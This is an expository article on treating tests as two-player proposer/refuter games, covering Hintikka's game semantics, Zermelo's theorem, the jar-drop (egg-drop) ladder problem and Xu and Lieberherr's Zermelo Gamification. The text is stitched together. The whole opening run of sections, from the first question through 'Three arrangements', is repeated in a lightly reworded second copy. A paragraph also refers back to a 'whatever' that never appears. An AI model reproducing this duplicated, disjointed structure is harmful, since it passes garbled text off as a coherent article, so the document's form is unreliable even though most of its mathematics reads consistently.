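# Testing as a Two-Player Game: Proposers, Refuters and What Such Games Show About AI Systems

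## What does it mean to treat a test as a game between two players?

Treating a test as a game means describing it as a contest between two players with opposite aims. One player, the proposer, makes a claim and has to defend it. The other, the refuter, tries to show that the claim fails. The claim might be that a program meets its specification, that a certain number of trials is enough to measure how much a jar can withstand, or that a mathematical sentence is true. Computer scientists came to the idea through software. *Testing, Optimization, and Games* (Yannakakis, 2004) describes test design as, among other things, "a game between tester and system under test", where the system is the program whose reliability is in question. Logicians had reached the idea earlier, while trying to explain what makes a sentence true.

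Many tests are not like games. A printed exam is a fixed list of questions, so a candidate's answer to the third has no effect on the fourth. An optician, however, chooses each new lens based on what the patient could read through the last one. People who test machines make the same distinction. *Active Automata Learning with Adaptive Distinguishing Sequences* (2019) covers how to work out which internal state a machine started in when the tester can only feed in inputs and watch the outputs. The tester can choose the whole sequence of inputs beforehand, which is called a preset test, or choose each new input after seeing the output from the last one, which is called an adaptive test.

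Choosing each question in light of earlier answers can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose somebody is thinking of a whole number from 1 to 16 and will answer only questions of the form "Is it greater than m?" A fixed list needs all fifteen such questions, because each is the only one that separates a particular pair of neighbouring numbers, as "Is it greater than 7?" separates 7 from 8. An adaptive questioner can halve the range each time and always find the number in four questions.

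The second player's role comes from that "whatever". To check that a plan works for all possible answers, imagine an opponent who picks the answers and wants the plan to fail. If even this opponent can't make it fail, the plan is sound.

### "There is" and "for every" as moves

The logician Jaakko Hintikka turned this kind of reasoning into a general set of rules, known as game-theoretical semantics. The rules start from ordinary argument. Bernardi (2024) gives two examples in *Zermelo Game*, an article about a piece of teaching software. Someone who claims that there is a number both even and prime must give an example, such as 2. Someone who claims that all four-sided polygons are squares loses if the listener points to an oblong. So the person making the claim picks the object for "there is", and the person doubting it picks the object for "for every".

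The philosopher C. S. Peirce had already explained "some" and "every" by who does the choosing, in a lecture of 1898, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Games*. Leon Henkin took up the idea in the late 1950s for infinitely long sentences, and Hintikka then extended it to "and", "or" and "not". Play begins with the outermost word of the claim and works inwards. Xu, Kadam and Lieberherr (2021), in *First-Order Problem Solving through Neural MCTS based Reinforcement Learning*, set out six cases:

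| Form of the claim | Who moves | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| There is an x such that… | Proposer | The proposer names an x, and play goes on with the claim about that x |
| For every x, … | Refuter | The refuter names an x, and play goes on with the claim about that x |
| A or B | Proposer | The proposer picks the half to defend |
| A and B | Refuter | The refuter picks the half that the proposer must defend |
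| Not A | Nobody | The players swap roles and play on with A |
| A plain fact, such as 1 + 3 = 4 | Nobody | The game ends; whoever is now proposer wins if it is true and loses if it is false |

The refuter chooses which part of "A and B" to challenge, as with "for every", because "A and B" means that every one of the two sentences holds.

In these games, a strategy is a rule for choosing a move in every situation the player might face. A winning strategy wins whatever the other player does. A claim is true exactly when the proposer has a winning strategy in its game.

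For example, let x and y each be 1, 2 or 3, and take the claim "For every y there is an x with x + y = 4." The refuter moves first and names a y. The proposer sees it and answers with x = 4 − y, which is 3 if y is 1, 2 if y is 2, and 1 if y is 3. The proposer has a winning strategy because this answer works for every y, so the claim is true.

If the claim is reversed to "There is an x such that for every y, x + y = 4", the proposer has to name x first. If x is 1 or 2, the refuter replies with 1 and the sum is too small. If x is 3, the refuter replies with 2 and the sum is 5. The refuter has the winning strategy, so the claim is false. Only the order of play has changed, and the refuter can now adapt to the proposer's choice. Bernardi cites work by Dubinsky and Yiparaki, who found that students struggle particularly with sentences in which "there is" comes before "for every".

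Swapping roles for "not" gives the right result. Suppose a player asserts that it is *not* the case that some x works for every y. After the swap, she is the refuter of the false claim that some x works for every y, and she can win with the replies from the last paragraph.

A claim is true exactly when the proposer has a winning *strategy*, so winning one game does not prove it. In the game for the false claim, the proposer might open with x = 2 and a careless refuter might reply with y = 2. The sum is 4, so the proposer wins even though the claim is false. A long run of such wins would not prove the claim either if the refuter kept making the same mistake.

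### Zermelo's theorem

In both versions of the example, one of the players could force a win, because in certain games exactly one of the two players has a winning strategy. This result is named after the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who published an analysis of chess in 1913. The usual conditions for this result are these.

- The game is finite, so that play always comes to an end.
- The players move in turn.
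- Each player sees every move made so far.
- There are no dice, shuffled cards or other chance events.
- Somebody wins and somebody loses; there are no draws.

Xu and Lieberherr (2020), in *Learning self-play agents for combinatorial optimization problems*, use the name "Zermelo game" for a game of this sort.

The proof works backwards from the end of the game. We first mark every final position with the name of the player who has won there. We then take any position whose possible next positions are all marked. If the player to move can reach a position marked with her own name, we mark this one for her too. Otherwise, every move leads to a position marked for her opponent, so we mark it for the opponent. A position marked for a player is a winning position for that player, meaning that she can win from there however her opponent plays. Since the game is finite, we eventually mark the opening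 position, and the player whose name it gets has a winning strategy, which is to keep moving to positions marked with her own name.

*Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) describes a game in which two players take turns choosing a number from 1 to 10, and whoever brings the running total to 100 or more wins. The full game tree is too large to draw, since the first four moves alone can go 10,000 ways, but the game can be solved by working backwards from the end. A player who has to move at 89 is in a losing position, because she must leave a total between 90 and 99, and her opponent can finish from any of these. A player who has to move at 78 is also in a losing position, because her opponent can then bring the total to 89. The other losing totals are 67, 56, 45, 34, 23, 12 and 1. The first player can therefore win by opening with 1 and then answering every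 n with 11 − n. One mistake is enough to lose this advantage, since opening with 2 would let the second player add 10 to reach 12 and then win the same way.

The condition that players alternate is unnecessary. In *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information*, Apt and Simon (2022) point out that their proof never uses it. A player may move three times in a row, as long as only one player moves at a time and the other can see each move.

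When one player's move is hidden from the other, there may be no winning strategy for either player. If the refuter in the game for "for every y there is an x" writes down y and keeps it hidden, the proposer no longer has a winning strategy, since no single x suits all three values of y. The refuter doesn't have one either, since the proposer might happen to choose the x that fits her y. The same can happen when players move at the same time, as in Matching Pennies, where each shows heads or tails and one of them wins if the coins agree. Chance can also leave both players without a winning strategy, as when a coin toss after the last move decides the winner.

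Allowing draws weakens the result less. Either one player can force a win, or the other can, or both can force at least a draw. *On Zermelo's theorem* (2016) extends this version to every two-player game with alternating moves and a finite number of stages. In tic-tac-toe and draughts, both players can force at least a draw. When the same textbook appeared in 2015, nobody knew which of the three cases applied to chess. So it may be possible to prove that somebody has a winning strategy without knowing what it is, or even who has it. The marking procedure would settle chess in principle, but there are far too many positions to mark.

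Schwalbe and Walker (1997), in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, went back to Zermelo's original German paper and found that he did not work backwards from the end of the game, and that he allowed for games that never stop, which he counted as draws. He mainly wanted to know how many moves a player in a winning position needs to force the win. Larson (2008), in *Introduction to Zermelo's 1913 and 1927b*, adds that Zermelo's arguments had gaps, one of which Dénes Kőnig repaired in 1927. László Kalmár proved the modern statement of the theorem soon afterwards, for a wider class of games.

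The question in Zermelo's 1913 paper does carry over. He wanted to know whether one can define the value of a position, and the best move in it, without psychological notions such as the "perfect player". One can, and this is useful for testing because it means that a small enough game has a right answer, or ground truth, about who ought to win and which moves preserve the win, regardless of how good the actual players are.

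### Three arrangements

Writers on testing describe at least three set-ups as games. These set-ups differ in the players' roles and in what counts as a win.

In one kind of game, a tester looks for a limit and the environment supplies the answers. In Xu and Lieberherr's ladder game, for example, the tester wants to find the highest rung from which a jar survives a fall, and the environment decides after each drop whether the jar has broken. The tester is the proposer because she claims that a given number of jars and drops is enough for a ladder of a given height. If the environment wins, it means that her plan was too weak or that she carried it out badly, rather than that anything is wrong with the jars.

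Reading malice into this environment would be a mistake. Hintikka suggested thinking of his two players as "Myself" and a hostile Nature, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls that story unconvincing because Nature's motives make no difference to the logic. I think the environment's motives make no difference in the ladder either.

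## What does it mean to treat a test as a game between two players?

Treating a test as a game means describing it as a contest between two players with opposite aims. One player, the proposer, makes a claim and has to show that it holds. The other, the refuter, tries to show that it fails. The claim might be that a program meets its specification, that a certain number of trials is enough to measure how much a jar can take, or that a sentence of mathematics is true. Computer scientists came to the idea through software. *Testing, Optimization, and Games* (Yannakakis, 2004) describes the design of tests as, among other things, "a game between tester and system under test", where the system is the program whose reliability is in question. Logicians had the idea earlier, while trying to explain what makes a sentence true.

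A test is like a game when the tester's next move depends on the last answer. An optician, for example, chooses each lens based on what the patient could read through the previous one. Many tests don't work this way. The questions in a printed exam are fixed, so a candidate's answer to the third has no effect on the fourth. People who test machines make the same distinction. *Active Automata Learning with Adaptive Distinguishing Sequences* (2019) deals with working out which internal state a machine started in when the tester can only feed in inputs and watch the outputs. In a preset test, the tester chooses the whole sequence of inputs beforehand. In an adaptive test, the tester chooses each new input after seeing the previous output.

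Choosing each question in light of earlier answers can greatly reduce the number of questions needed. Suppose somebody is thinking of a whole number from 1 to 16 and will answer only questions of the form "Is it greater than m?" A list fixed in advance must include all fifteen such questions, since without "Is it greater than 7?", for example, it couldn't distinguish 7 from 8. An adaptive questioner can halve the range each time and always find the number in four questions.

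That "whatever" introduces the second player. We can check that a plan works for all possible answers by imagining an opponent who picks the answers and wants the plan to fail. If this opponent can't make it fail, the plan is sound.

### "There is" and "for every" as moves

The logician Jaakko Hintikka turned this kind of reasoning into a general set of rules, called game-theoretical semantics, which starts from ordinary argument. *Zermelo Game* (Bernardi, 2024), an article about teaching software, gives two examples. Someone who claims that there is a number both even and prime has to name one, and can name 2. Someone who claims that all four-sided polygons are squares loses as soon as the listener points to an oblong. So the person making the claim picks the object when the claim says "there is", and the person doubting it picks when the claim says "for every".

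The philosopher C. S. Peirce had already explained "some" and "every" by who does the choosing, in a lecture of 1898, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Games*. Leon Henkin took up the idea in the late 1950s for infinitely long sentences, and Hintikka then extended it to "and", "or" and "not". Play begins with the outermost word of the claim and works inwards. Xu, Kadam and Lieberherr (2021), in *First-Order Problem Solving through Neural MCTS based Reinforcement Learning*, set out six cases:

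| Form of the claim | Who moves | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| There is an x such that… | Proposer | The proposer names an x, and play goes on with the claim about that x |
| For every x, … | Refuter | The refuter names an x, and play goes on with the claim about that x |
| A or B | Proposer | The proposer picks the half to defend |
| A and B | Refuter | The refuter picks the half that the proposer must defend |
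| Not A | Nobody | The players swap roles and play on with A |
| A plain fact, such as 1 + 3 = 4 | Nobody | The game ends; whoever is now proposer wins if it is true and loses if it is false |

"A and B" says that each of the two sentences holds, so the refuter chooses between them, as with "for every".

A strategy is a rule for choosing a move in every situation the player might face. A winning strategy wins whatever the other player does. A claim is true exactly when the proposer has a winning strategy in the game for that claim.

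For example, suppose x and y can each be 1, 2 or 3, and the claim is "For every y there is an x with x + y = 4." The refuter moves first and picks y. The proposer sees this choice and answers with x = 4 − y, which is 3 if y is 1, 2 if y is 2, and 1 if y is 3. The proposer therefore has a winning strategy, so the claim is true.

If the order is reversed, the claim becomes "There is an x such that for every y, x + y = 4," and the proposer has to name x first. If x is 1 or 2, the refuter replies with 1 and the sum is too small. If x is 3, the refuter replies with 2 and the sum is 5. The refuter has a winning strategy, so the claim is false. The numbers and the equation are the same as before, but now the refuter can adapt to the proposer's choice. Bernardi cites work by Dubinsky and Yiparaki, who found that students struggle particularly with sentences in which "there is" comes before "for every".

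The two players swap roles when a claim is negated. Suppose a player correctly asserts that it is *not* the case that some x works for every y. She becomes the refuter of the claim that some x works for every y, and because that claim is false, she now has the winning replies to it.

A claim is true if the proposer has a winning strategy, one that works whatever the refuter plays, but the proposer can also win a game without one. In the game for the false claim, the proposer might open with x = 2 and a careless refuter might reply with y = 2. The sum is 4, so the proposer wins, but the claim is still false. Even a long run of such wins would not show that the claim was true if the refuter kept making the same mistake.

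### Zermelo's theorem

In both versions of the example, one of the players could force a win. This follows from a result named after the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who published an analysis of chess in 1913. In games that meet certain conditions, exactly one of the two players has a winning strategy. The usual conditions are as follows.

- The game is finite, so that play always comes to an end.
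- The players move in turn.
- Each player sees all the earlier moves.
- There are no dice, shuffled cards or other chance events.
- Somebody wins and somebody loses; there are no draws.

Xu and Lieberherr (2020), in *Learning self-play agents for combinatorial optimization problems*, use the name "Zermelo game" for a game of this sort.

The proof works backwards from the end of the game. We first mark every final position with the name of the player who has won there. We then repeatedly take an unmarked position whose possible next positions are all marked. If the player to move can reach a position marked with her own name, we mark this one with her name too. Otherwise, every move leads to a position marked with her opponent's name, so we mark it with the opponent's name. Because the game is finite, the marking eventually reaches the opening position. The player whose name marks that position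 has a winning strategy, which is to keep moving to positions marked with her own name. Any position marked with a player's name is a winning position for her, meaning that she can win from there whatever her opponent does.

*Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) gives an example in which two players take turns choosing a number from 1 to 10, and whoever brings the running total to 100 or more wins. The full game tree is too large to draw, since the first four moves alone can go 10,000 ways, but the game can be solved by working backwards from the end. A player who has to move at 89 is in a losing position, because she must leave a total between 90 and 99 and her opponent can reach 100 from any of these. A player who has to move at 78 is also in a losing position, because her opponent can then bring the total to 89. The other losing totals are 67, 56, 45, 34,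 23, 12 and 1. The first player can therefore win by opening with 1 and then answering every n with 11 − n. A single mistake can lose this advantage. If the first player opens with 2 instead, the second can add 10 to reach 12 and win by the same method.

The condition that players alternate turns is unnecessary. Apt and Simon (2022) point out in *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* that their proof never uses it. A player may move three times in a row, as long as only one player moves at a time and the other can see each move.

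When a player's move is hidden, it is possible that neither player has a winning strategy. If the refuter in the game for "for every y there is an x" writes y on a slip of paper and keeps it hidden, the proposer no longer has a winning strategy, because no single x suits all three values of y. The refuter does not have one either, because the proposer might happen to choose an x that fits her y. The same thing happens when players move at the same time, as in Matching Pennies, where each shows heads or tails and one wins if the coins match, the other if they don't. Chance can have the same effect. If a coin toss after the last move decides the winner, no rule for choosing moves can guarantee a win.

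Allowing draws weakens the result less. There are then three possibilities: one player can force a win, the other can, or both can guarantee at least a draw. *On Zermelo's theorem* (2016) extends this version to every two-player game with alternating moves and a finite number of stages. In tic-tac-toe and draughts, both players can guarantee a draw. When the same textbook appeared in 2015, nobody knew which of the three classes chess belonged to. So it can be proved that somebody has a winning strategy without anyone knowing what it is, or even who has it. The marking procedure would settle chess in principle, but there are far too many positions to mark.

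Schwalbe and Walker (1997), in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, read Zermelo's paper in the original German and found that he did not work backwards from the end of the game, and that he allowed for games that never stop, counting them as draws. He mainly wanted to know how many moves a player in a winning position needs to force the win. Larson (2008), in *Introduction to Zermelo's 1913 and 1927b*, adds that Zermelo's arguments had gaps, one of which Dénes Kőnig repaired in 1927. László Kalmár proved the modern statement of Zermelo's theorem soon afterwards, for a wider class of games.

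Zermelo's question in the 1913 paper does carry over. He asked whether one can define the value of a position, and the best move in it, without psychological notions such as the "perfect player". One can, and this is useful for testing because it means that a small enough game has a ground truth about who should win and which moves preserve the win, regardless of how good the actual players are.

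### Three arrangements

Writers on testing describe at least three set-ups as games. These differ in the players' roles and in what counts as a win.

In one kind of game, a tester looks for a limit and the environment supplies the answers. In Xu and Lieberherr's ladder game, for example, the tester wants to find the highest rung from which a jar survives a fall, and the environment decides after each drop whether the jar has broken. The tester is the proposer because she claims that a certain number of jars and drops is enough to find that rung on a ladder of a given height. If the environment wins, the tester's plan was too weak or she carried it out badly, and the jars are not at fault.

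This environment is not malicious. Hintikka suggested thinking of his two players as "Myself" and a hostile Nature, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls that story unconvincing, since Nature's motives make no difference to the logic. Motives make no difference in the ladder either, where the unhelpful answers are just a way of covering all possible answers at once.

In *Tester versus Bug*, van den Bos and Stoelinga (2018) describe a game in which the tester plays against the system under test itself, a program that takes inputs and produces outputs. The tester controls the inputs and the system controls the outputs. A test case is a strategy for choosing, at each step, whether to supply an input, wait for an output, or stop and record a pass. The test fails if the system produces an output that the specification prohibits. The tester is the refuter, because a failed test refutes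 the claim that the system conforms to its specification. A pass is much weaker evidence, since it covers only one of many possible sequences of inputs and outputs.

Both sides choose at once, so this is not a Zermelo game. A music player may reach the end of its playlist just as the listener presses "quit", and the game needs a rule for which event counts. Van den Bos and Stoelinga list four possible assumptions: the input always goes first, the output always goes first, either may go first, or the tester gets her input in after a finite number of tries. They concede that treating the program as an opponent is too pessimistic, since a real program does not try to make testing difficult. In *Play to Test*, Blass, Gurevich and colleagues (2005) speak of "games against nature" and borrow methods from the theory of Markov decision processes, which deals with choices whose results depend partly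 on chance.

In the remaining arrangement, both players are learning systems, and the test is how they score against each other. Duels in which language models set one another puzzles work this way. Xu and Lieberherr also train their neural network like this, matching each new version against the old one, twenty times in each role, and keeping the new version if it wins a large enough share. Each version has to play both roles because, unlike in chess, the two players have different moves to choose from and one may have a much easier time, as Xu and colleagues stress.

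In theory, the ladder game therefore sets a tester against all possible answers, but when it is run on a computer, one network plays another. A win for the tester may then mean that her plan is sound or that the network playing the environment answered badly. An even score is also ambiguous. Two perfect players who swap roles after every match would each win half, since whoever holds the favoured role always wins, but two equally poor players would also come out about even. Telling these cases apart requires the ground truth. The attacker-and-defender games in *Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Solve Erdos-Selfridge-Spencer Games?* (2017) are attractive because mathematicians can work out the best play in them completely. Researchers can therefore check a learner's moves against the best play, whether attacker and defender train separately or against each other.

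## How is the ladder-and-jars test turned into a game against the environment?

In the Highest Safe Rung problem, a tester has a ladder, k identical jars and q tests. In each test, she drops one jar from one level and sees whether it breaks. If it survives, she can use it again. She wants to find the highest level from which a jar survives, and the problem is to find the tallest ladder for which she can be certain of doing so.

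*Highest Safe Rung Problem* (Lieberherr and Chen, 2014), a course handout, takes its jars from an exercise in a textbook by Kleinberg and Tardos. The exercise compares two plans. The first halves the range each time, as in the guessing game with numbers from 1 to 16. On a ladder with 128 levels, this takes only seven drops but can break seven jars. The second starts at the bottom and climbs one level at a time until the jar breaks. This breaks at most one jar but can take 127 drops. With two or three jars, the best plan is somewhere in between.

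Many people know the same problem as the egg-drop puzzle, with eggs and the floors of a building. Parks and Wills (2022), in *Two Eggs Any Style*, state its assumptions. The eggs are equally strong, an egg that survives a drop is not weakened by it, and an egg that breaks from one height would break from any greater height. A break therefore shows that this level and every higher one are unsafe, while a survival shows that this level and every lower one are safe.

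In their 2020 journal article, Xu and Lieberherr count the ground as a level, on which a jar is always safe. A ladder with n levels has levels 0 to n − 1. The tester can drop a jar from any level except the ground, and there are n possible answers. Writers on the egg version of the puzzle usually count only the floors above the ground, so their figures are one lower. Parks and Wills find that two eggs and three drops are enough for six floors, which makes seven levels here. In *Learning Self-Game-Play Agents for Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, Xu and Lieberherr (2019) mixed the two conventions, leaving the ground out of the recursive definition but counting it in the solutions.

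### How a broken jar becomes a move

Let G(k,q,n) be the claim that some plan always finds the highest safe rung on a ladder with n levels, using at most k jars and q tests. We can define G recursively in terms of smaller ladders.

- If n = 1, the claim is true, because the ground is the only level.
- If n is greater than 1 and there are no jars or no tests, the claim is false.
- Otherwise, the claim is true exactly when there is a level m, from 1 to n − 1, such that G(k−1,q−1,m) and G(k,q−1,n−m) are both true.

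The last line describes a drop from level m. If the jar breaks, the highest safe rung is one of the m levels from 0 to m − 1, and the tester has one fewer jar and one fewer test. If the jar survives, the highest safe rung is one of the n − m levels from m up. She has used a test but no jar, and level m becomes the ground of a shorter ladder.

To add a second player to this definition, Xu and Lieberherr rewrite its last line as "there is an m such that for every result a", where a is either "break" or "not break". If a is "break", G(k−1,q−1,m) must hold, and if a is "not break", G(k,q−1,n−m) must hold. Under Hintikka's rules, the refuter chooses the value in a "for every", so the refuter now plays the environment and decides whether the jar breaks. If the refuter chooses "break", only the first condition has to hold, and the players continue with just the lower part of the ladder.

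The rewriting is not strictly necessary, since Hintikka's rules also let the refuter choose which half of an "and" to attack. Xu and Lieberherr use "for every" because their general method takes problems that contain both "for every" and "there is".

Xu and Lieberherr's 2019 version reached the same game by another route. It began with the claim that some plan works for every possible rung. Taken literally, this gives a two-move game in which the tester writes out her whole plan and the environment then picks a rung. The first move in that game has too many options. A ladder with eight levels has only seven possible first drops but 429 complete plans, even leaving out those with pointless drops. Xu and Lieberherr noticed that the hidden rung affects play only through the result of each drop, and each drop has only two possible results. So they let the tester name one level at a time and the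 environment name one result at a time. The game becomes longer, with up to 2q moves, but each move has far fewer options.

### An environment that never fixes the rung

On a real ladder, the highest safe rung is fixed before anyone drops a jar. In the game, the environment can answer each drop as it likes and leave the rung undecided until the end. This is fair because the same plans are certain to work in both cases.

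Suppose the tester has a plan that finds the highest safe rung on every real ladder, and she uses it against the uncommitted environment. Each drop divides the remaining levels into a lower and an upper part, neither empty, and the environment's answer keeps one of them. So at least one level always agrees with all the answers so far. Let x be such a level at the end of the game. On a real ladder whose highest safe rung was x, the tester would have received the same answers and made the same drops. Her plan would have left x as the only possibility there, so it does here too.

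Conversely, a plan that beats the uncommitted environment whatever it answers also works on any real ladder, because the environment could have given the same answers that the ladder produces.

*Adversary Arguments*, lecture notes from the University of Illinois, makes the same point about algorithms in general. An algorithm that learns about its input only through queries cannot distinguish a malicious adversary from an honest user who chose the input in advance. The notes illustrate this with a version of three-card monte in which the adversary shows a zero on every card the player turns over. If the player stops with one card unturned, the adversary can still make that card a zero or a one.

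The argument about the ladder works only if the environment cannot contradict itself, so the rules let the tester drop jars only from levels whose result is still unknown. Parks and Wills prove that this restriction does not hurt her, since any plan that includes a drop whose result is already known can be changed into one that has no such drops and is no longer than the original.

### How tall can the ladder be?

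Let N(k,q) be the number of levels in the tallest ladder that k jars and q tests can handle. They can handle any shorter ladder too, since the tester can imagine extra rungs at the top from which every jar breaks. So G(k,q,n) is true exactly when n is at most N(k,q).

A first drop from level m is safe for the tester only if she can handle both parts of the ladder afterwards. The lower part has m levels, so m can be at most N(k−1,q−1). The upper part has n − m levels, so n − m can be at most N(k,q−1). Adding these limits shows that n can be at most N(k−1,q−1) + N(k,q−1). A ladder of exactly this height is still possible, because the tester can make her first drop from level N(k−1,q−1) and both parts will then be as tall as she can manage. Therefore

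N(k,q) = N(k−1,q−1) + N(k,q−1).

In the 2019 version, Xu and Lieberherr describe this as joining two ladders end to end and making the first drop at the join. With no jars or no tests, the tester can handle only the ground, so N(0,q) = N(k,0) = 1. Every other value follows by addition:

| Tests | 0 jars | 1 jar | 2 jars | 3 jars | 4 jars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
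| 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 11 | 15 | 16 |

Each number is the sum of the number directly above it and the number to the left of that one. The 7, for example, is 4 + 3. The values with no more jars than tests form Bernoulli's triangle. To the right of the triangle the numbers stop growing, since a tester with three tests has no use for a fourth jar.

There is also a direct formula, which Parks and Wills prove by counting results. If B stands for a jar that breaks and S for one that survives, each run of the plan becomes a string of letters. If a run breaks the last jar early, S's can be added at the end to make q letters. On the tallest possible ladder, every string of q letters with at most k B's then belongs to exactly one level. The number of strings with exactly i B's is the binomial coefficient C(q,i), the number of ways to choose i places out of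 q, so N(k,q) is the sum C(q,0) + C(q,1) + … + C(q,k). This count also gives the recursive formula, since a string that begins with B can have at most k − 1 more B's in its other q − 1 places, while a string that begins with S can still have up to k.

Parks and Wills trace the puzzle to a 1996 book, which asked how many drops two eggs would need in a 36-floor building. With eight drops the sum is 1 + 8 + 28 = 37 levels, exactly the 36 floors plus the ground. *An O(log N) Time Algorithm for the Generalized Egg Dropping Problem* (Papadopoulos, 2026) leaves out the first term because it doesn't count the ground, and gives a fast method for finding the smallest number of drops. For a billion floors, the answer is 166 with five eggs and would be 30 with unlimited eggs.

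Xu and Lieberherr say the problem isn't hard. They chose it because they could easily compute the right answer and compare a learning program's moves with it.

### Which tests are correct?

A correct move for the tester is a drop that keeps her in a winning position. A drop from level m does this if m is at most N(k−1,q−1) and n − m is at most N(k,q−1). The second condition means that m must be at least n − N(k,q−1), so the correct tests are all the levels from n − N(k,q−1) to N(k−1,q−1), excluding any below level 1 or above the top of the ladder. If n is greater than N(k,q), the lower limit is above the upper one and no test is correct.

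The range contains N(k,q) − n + 1 levels before any such trimming. The tallest ladder therefore has only one correct first test, and each level we take off the ladder adds one more. With three jars and seven tests, the tallest ladder has 64 levels and the tester must start at level 22. With 63 levels, she can start at 21 or 22. Papadopoulos's plan uses the top of the range, going up from the highest level known to be safe by as much as the remaining jars and tests allow. It switches to halving the remaining levels once there are enough jars left to do so with every drop.

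Now take two jars and three tests. The table gives N(1,2) = 3, N(2,2) = 4 and N(2,3) = 7. On a ladder with seven levels, the correct first tests go from 7 − 4 = 3 to 3, so level 3 is the only one. If the jar breaks there, levels 0, 1 and 2 remain, and with a single jar the tester has to climb. If it survives, levels 3 to 6 remain with two jars and two tests, and the only correct test is level 5, in the middle. The whole plan looks like this:

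| Highest safe rung | First drop | Second drop | Third drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Level 3, breaks | Level 1, breaks | None |
| 1 | Level 3, breaks | Level 1, survives | Level 2, breaks |
| 2 | Level 3, breaks | Level 1, survives | Level 2, survives |
| 3 | Level 3, survives | Level 5, breaks | Level 4, breaks |
| 4 | Level 3, survives | Level 5, breaks | Level 4, survives |
| 5 | Level 3, survives | Level 5, survives | Level 6, breaks |
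| 6 | Level 3, survives | Level 5, survives | Level 6, survives |

Three drops have eight possible series of results. The missing one is three breaks in a row, which would take a third jar.

A plan can fail even if its first test is correct. To show students how to write down a plan, Lieberherr and Chen print one for a ladder with nine levels. It starts at level 4, goes to level 2 if the jar breaks, and goes to level 1 if the next jar breaks too. This plan works with three jars and four tests. If the tester has only two jars, a four-test plan still exists, since N(2,4) = 11, and level 4 is still a correct first test, but level 2 is now a mistake. After the first jar breaks, the answer could be any of the four levels from 0 to 3, and she has one jar left, so she has to try level 1 next. If she drops her last jar from level 2 instead, the environment answers "break", and she can't find out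 whether level 1 was safe.

### Which answers are correct?

The same two limits determine the environment's correct answers. After a drop from level m, the answer "break" leaves the tester with m levels, which is too many for her to handle if m > N(k−1,q−1), so the environment wins. The answer "not break" leaves n − m levels and wins for the environment if n − m > N(k,q−1).

If n is at most N(k,q), the two conditions can't both hold for the same m. The environment then has one winning answer if the tester has dropped from a wrong level, and none if she has dropped from a correct one. If n is greater than N(k,q), then for every m at least one condition holds, so the environment has a winning answer to every test. On a ladder that is only one level too tall, exactly one answer to each test wins. On taller ladders, either answer wins for some tests in the middle.

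With two jars, three tests and eight levels, the tester can handle at most three levels if the first test breaks the jar and four if it doesn't. This table's last column shows the rule that Xu and Lieberherr published in 2020 for ladders that are too tall.

| First test | Levels left if it breaks | Levels left if it survives | Winning answer | Printed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | Not break | Break |
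| 2 | 2 | 6 | Not break | Break |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | Not break | Either |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | Break | Either |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | Break | Not break |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | Break | Not break |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | Break | Not break |

The printed rule seems to have "break" and "not break" the wrong way round. If the environment answered "break" to a first drop from level 2, the tester would have one jar and two tests for two levels, and she would win. The rule also allows either answer at levels 3 and 4, where only one of them wins. The 2019 version counts every answer as correct when the ladder is too tall, which can't be right either, since "break" at level 2 still loses the game for the environment. If the program that scored the training games used either rule, its scores for the environment on such ladders would be unreliable.

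Suppose the tester starts at level 3 anyway, as if the ladder had seven levels. The environment answers "not break", so the highest safe level could be anywhere from 3 to 7. She then tries level 5 and level 6 and gets the same answer both times. She has no tests left, and the highest safe level could be 6 or 7.

On a real ladder with eight levels, the same plan would find the rung six times out of eight, failing only if the rung was 6 or 7. Someone who tried it on a few real ladders might well conclude that it worked. The uncommitted environment leads the tester to those two levels every time, so playing against it is a good way to find out whether a plan is certain to work but a poor way to estimate how often it would work in practice.

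### The two phases of Zermelo Gamification

So far the tester has received a ladder of a given height. The original problem also includes finding the greatest height, and Xu and Lieberherr make this part of the game. In a method they call Zermelo Gamification, they write an optimisation problem as a logical sentence and turn the sentence into a Zermelo game. For the ladder, the sentence is: "There is an n such that G(k,q,n) is true, and for every n′ greater than n, G(k,q,n′) is not true."

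In the proposal phase, the proposer names a number n, and the refuter must disagree with it in one of two ways. If she thinks n is too large, she attacks the claim G(k,q,n). The proposer must then act as the tester on a ladder with n levels, and the refuter plays the environment. Xu and Lieberherr confusingly say in this case that the refuter "accepts" n, meaning that she is willing to play on that ladder.

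If the refuter thinks that n is too small, she "rejects" it and offers n + 1 as still possible. She never needs to offer anything larger, because if a taller ladder is possible then so is one with n + 1 levels. The dispute is now about the claim that G(k,q,n+1) is *not* true, and Hintikka's rule for "not" makes the players swap roles. The refuter has to do the testing herself to show that n + 1 levels are possible, and the original proposer plays the environment.

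In the refutation phase, tests and answers alternate. The tester wins when only one level is left. The environment wins if the jars or the tests run out before that.

With two jars and three tests, the only winning proposal is 7. If the refuter accepts it, the proposer becomes the tester and can win by testing level 3 first. If the refuter rejects it, she has to test a ladder with eight levels herself, and the proposer can beat her with the answers in the table. A proposal of 6 loses because the refuter can offer 7 and then find the rung, and a proposal of 8 loses because the refuter can accept it and play the environment. A winning strategy therefore includes both the solution to the problem and the plan that goes with it.

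If the proposer could name any whole number, the opening position would have infinitely many moves. No number above 2^q can be right, so the choices can be limited without excluding the correct answer. For seven jars and seven tests, where the answer is 128, Xu and Lieberherr allow numbers from 1 to 130.

The method also applies to problems other than ladders. The 2019 version describes a game about the expression xy + (1 − x)(1 − y²), in which the proposer names a target z, the refuter picks x, and the proposer picks y to make the expression at least z. The refuter moves first in the refutation phase because the claim has the form "for every x there is a y". If x and y can each be 0, ½ or 1, the largest target the proposer can defend is 0.625. The refuter's best choice is x = ½, and the proposer answers with y = ½. As x and y are allowed more values between 0 and 1, the largest target approaches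 (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618.

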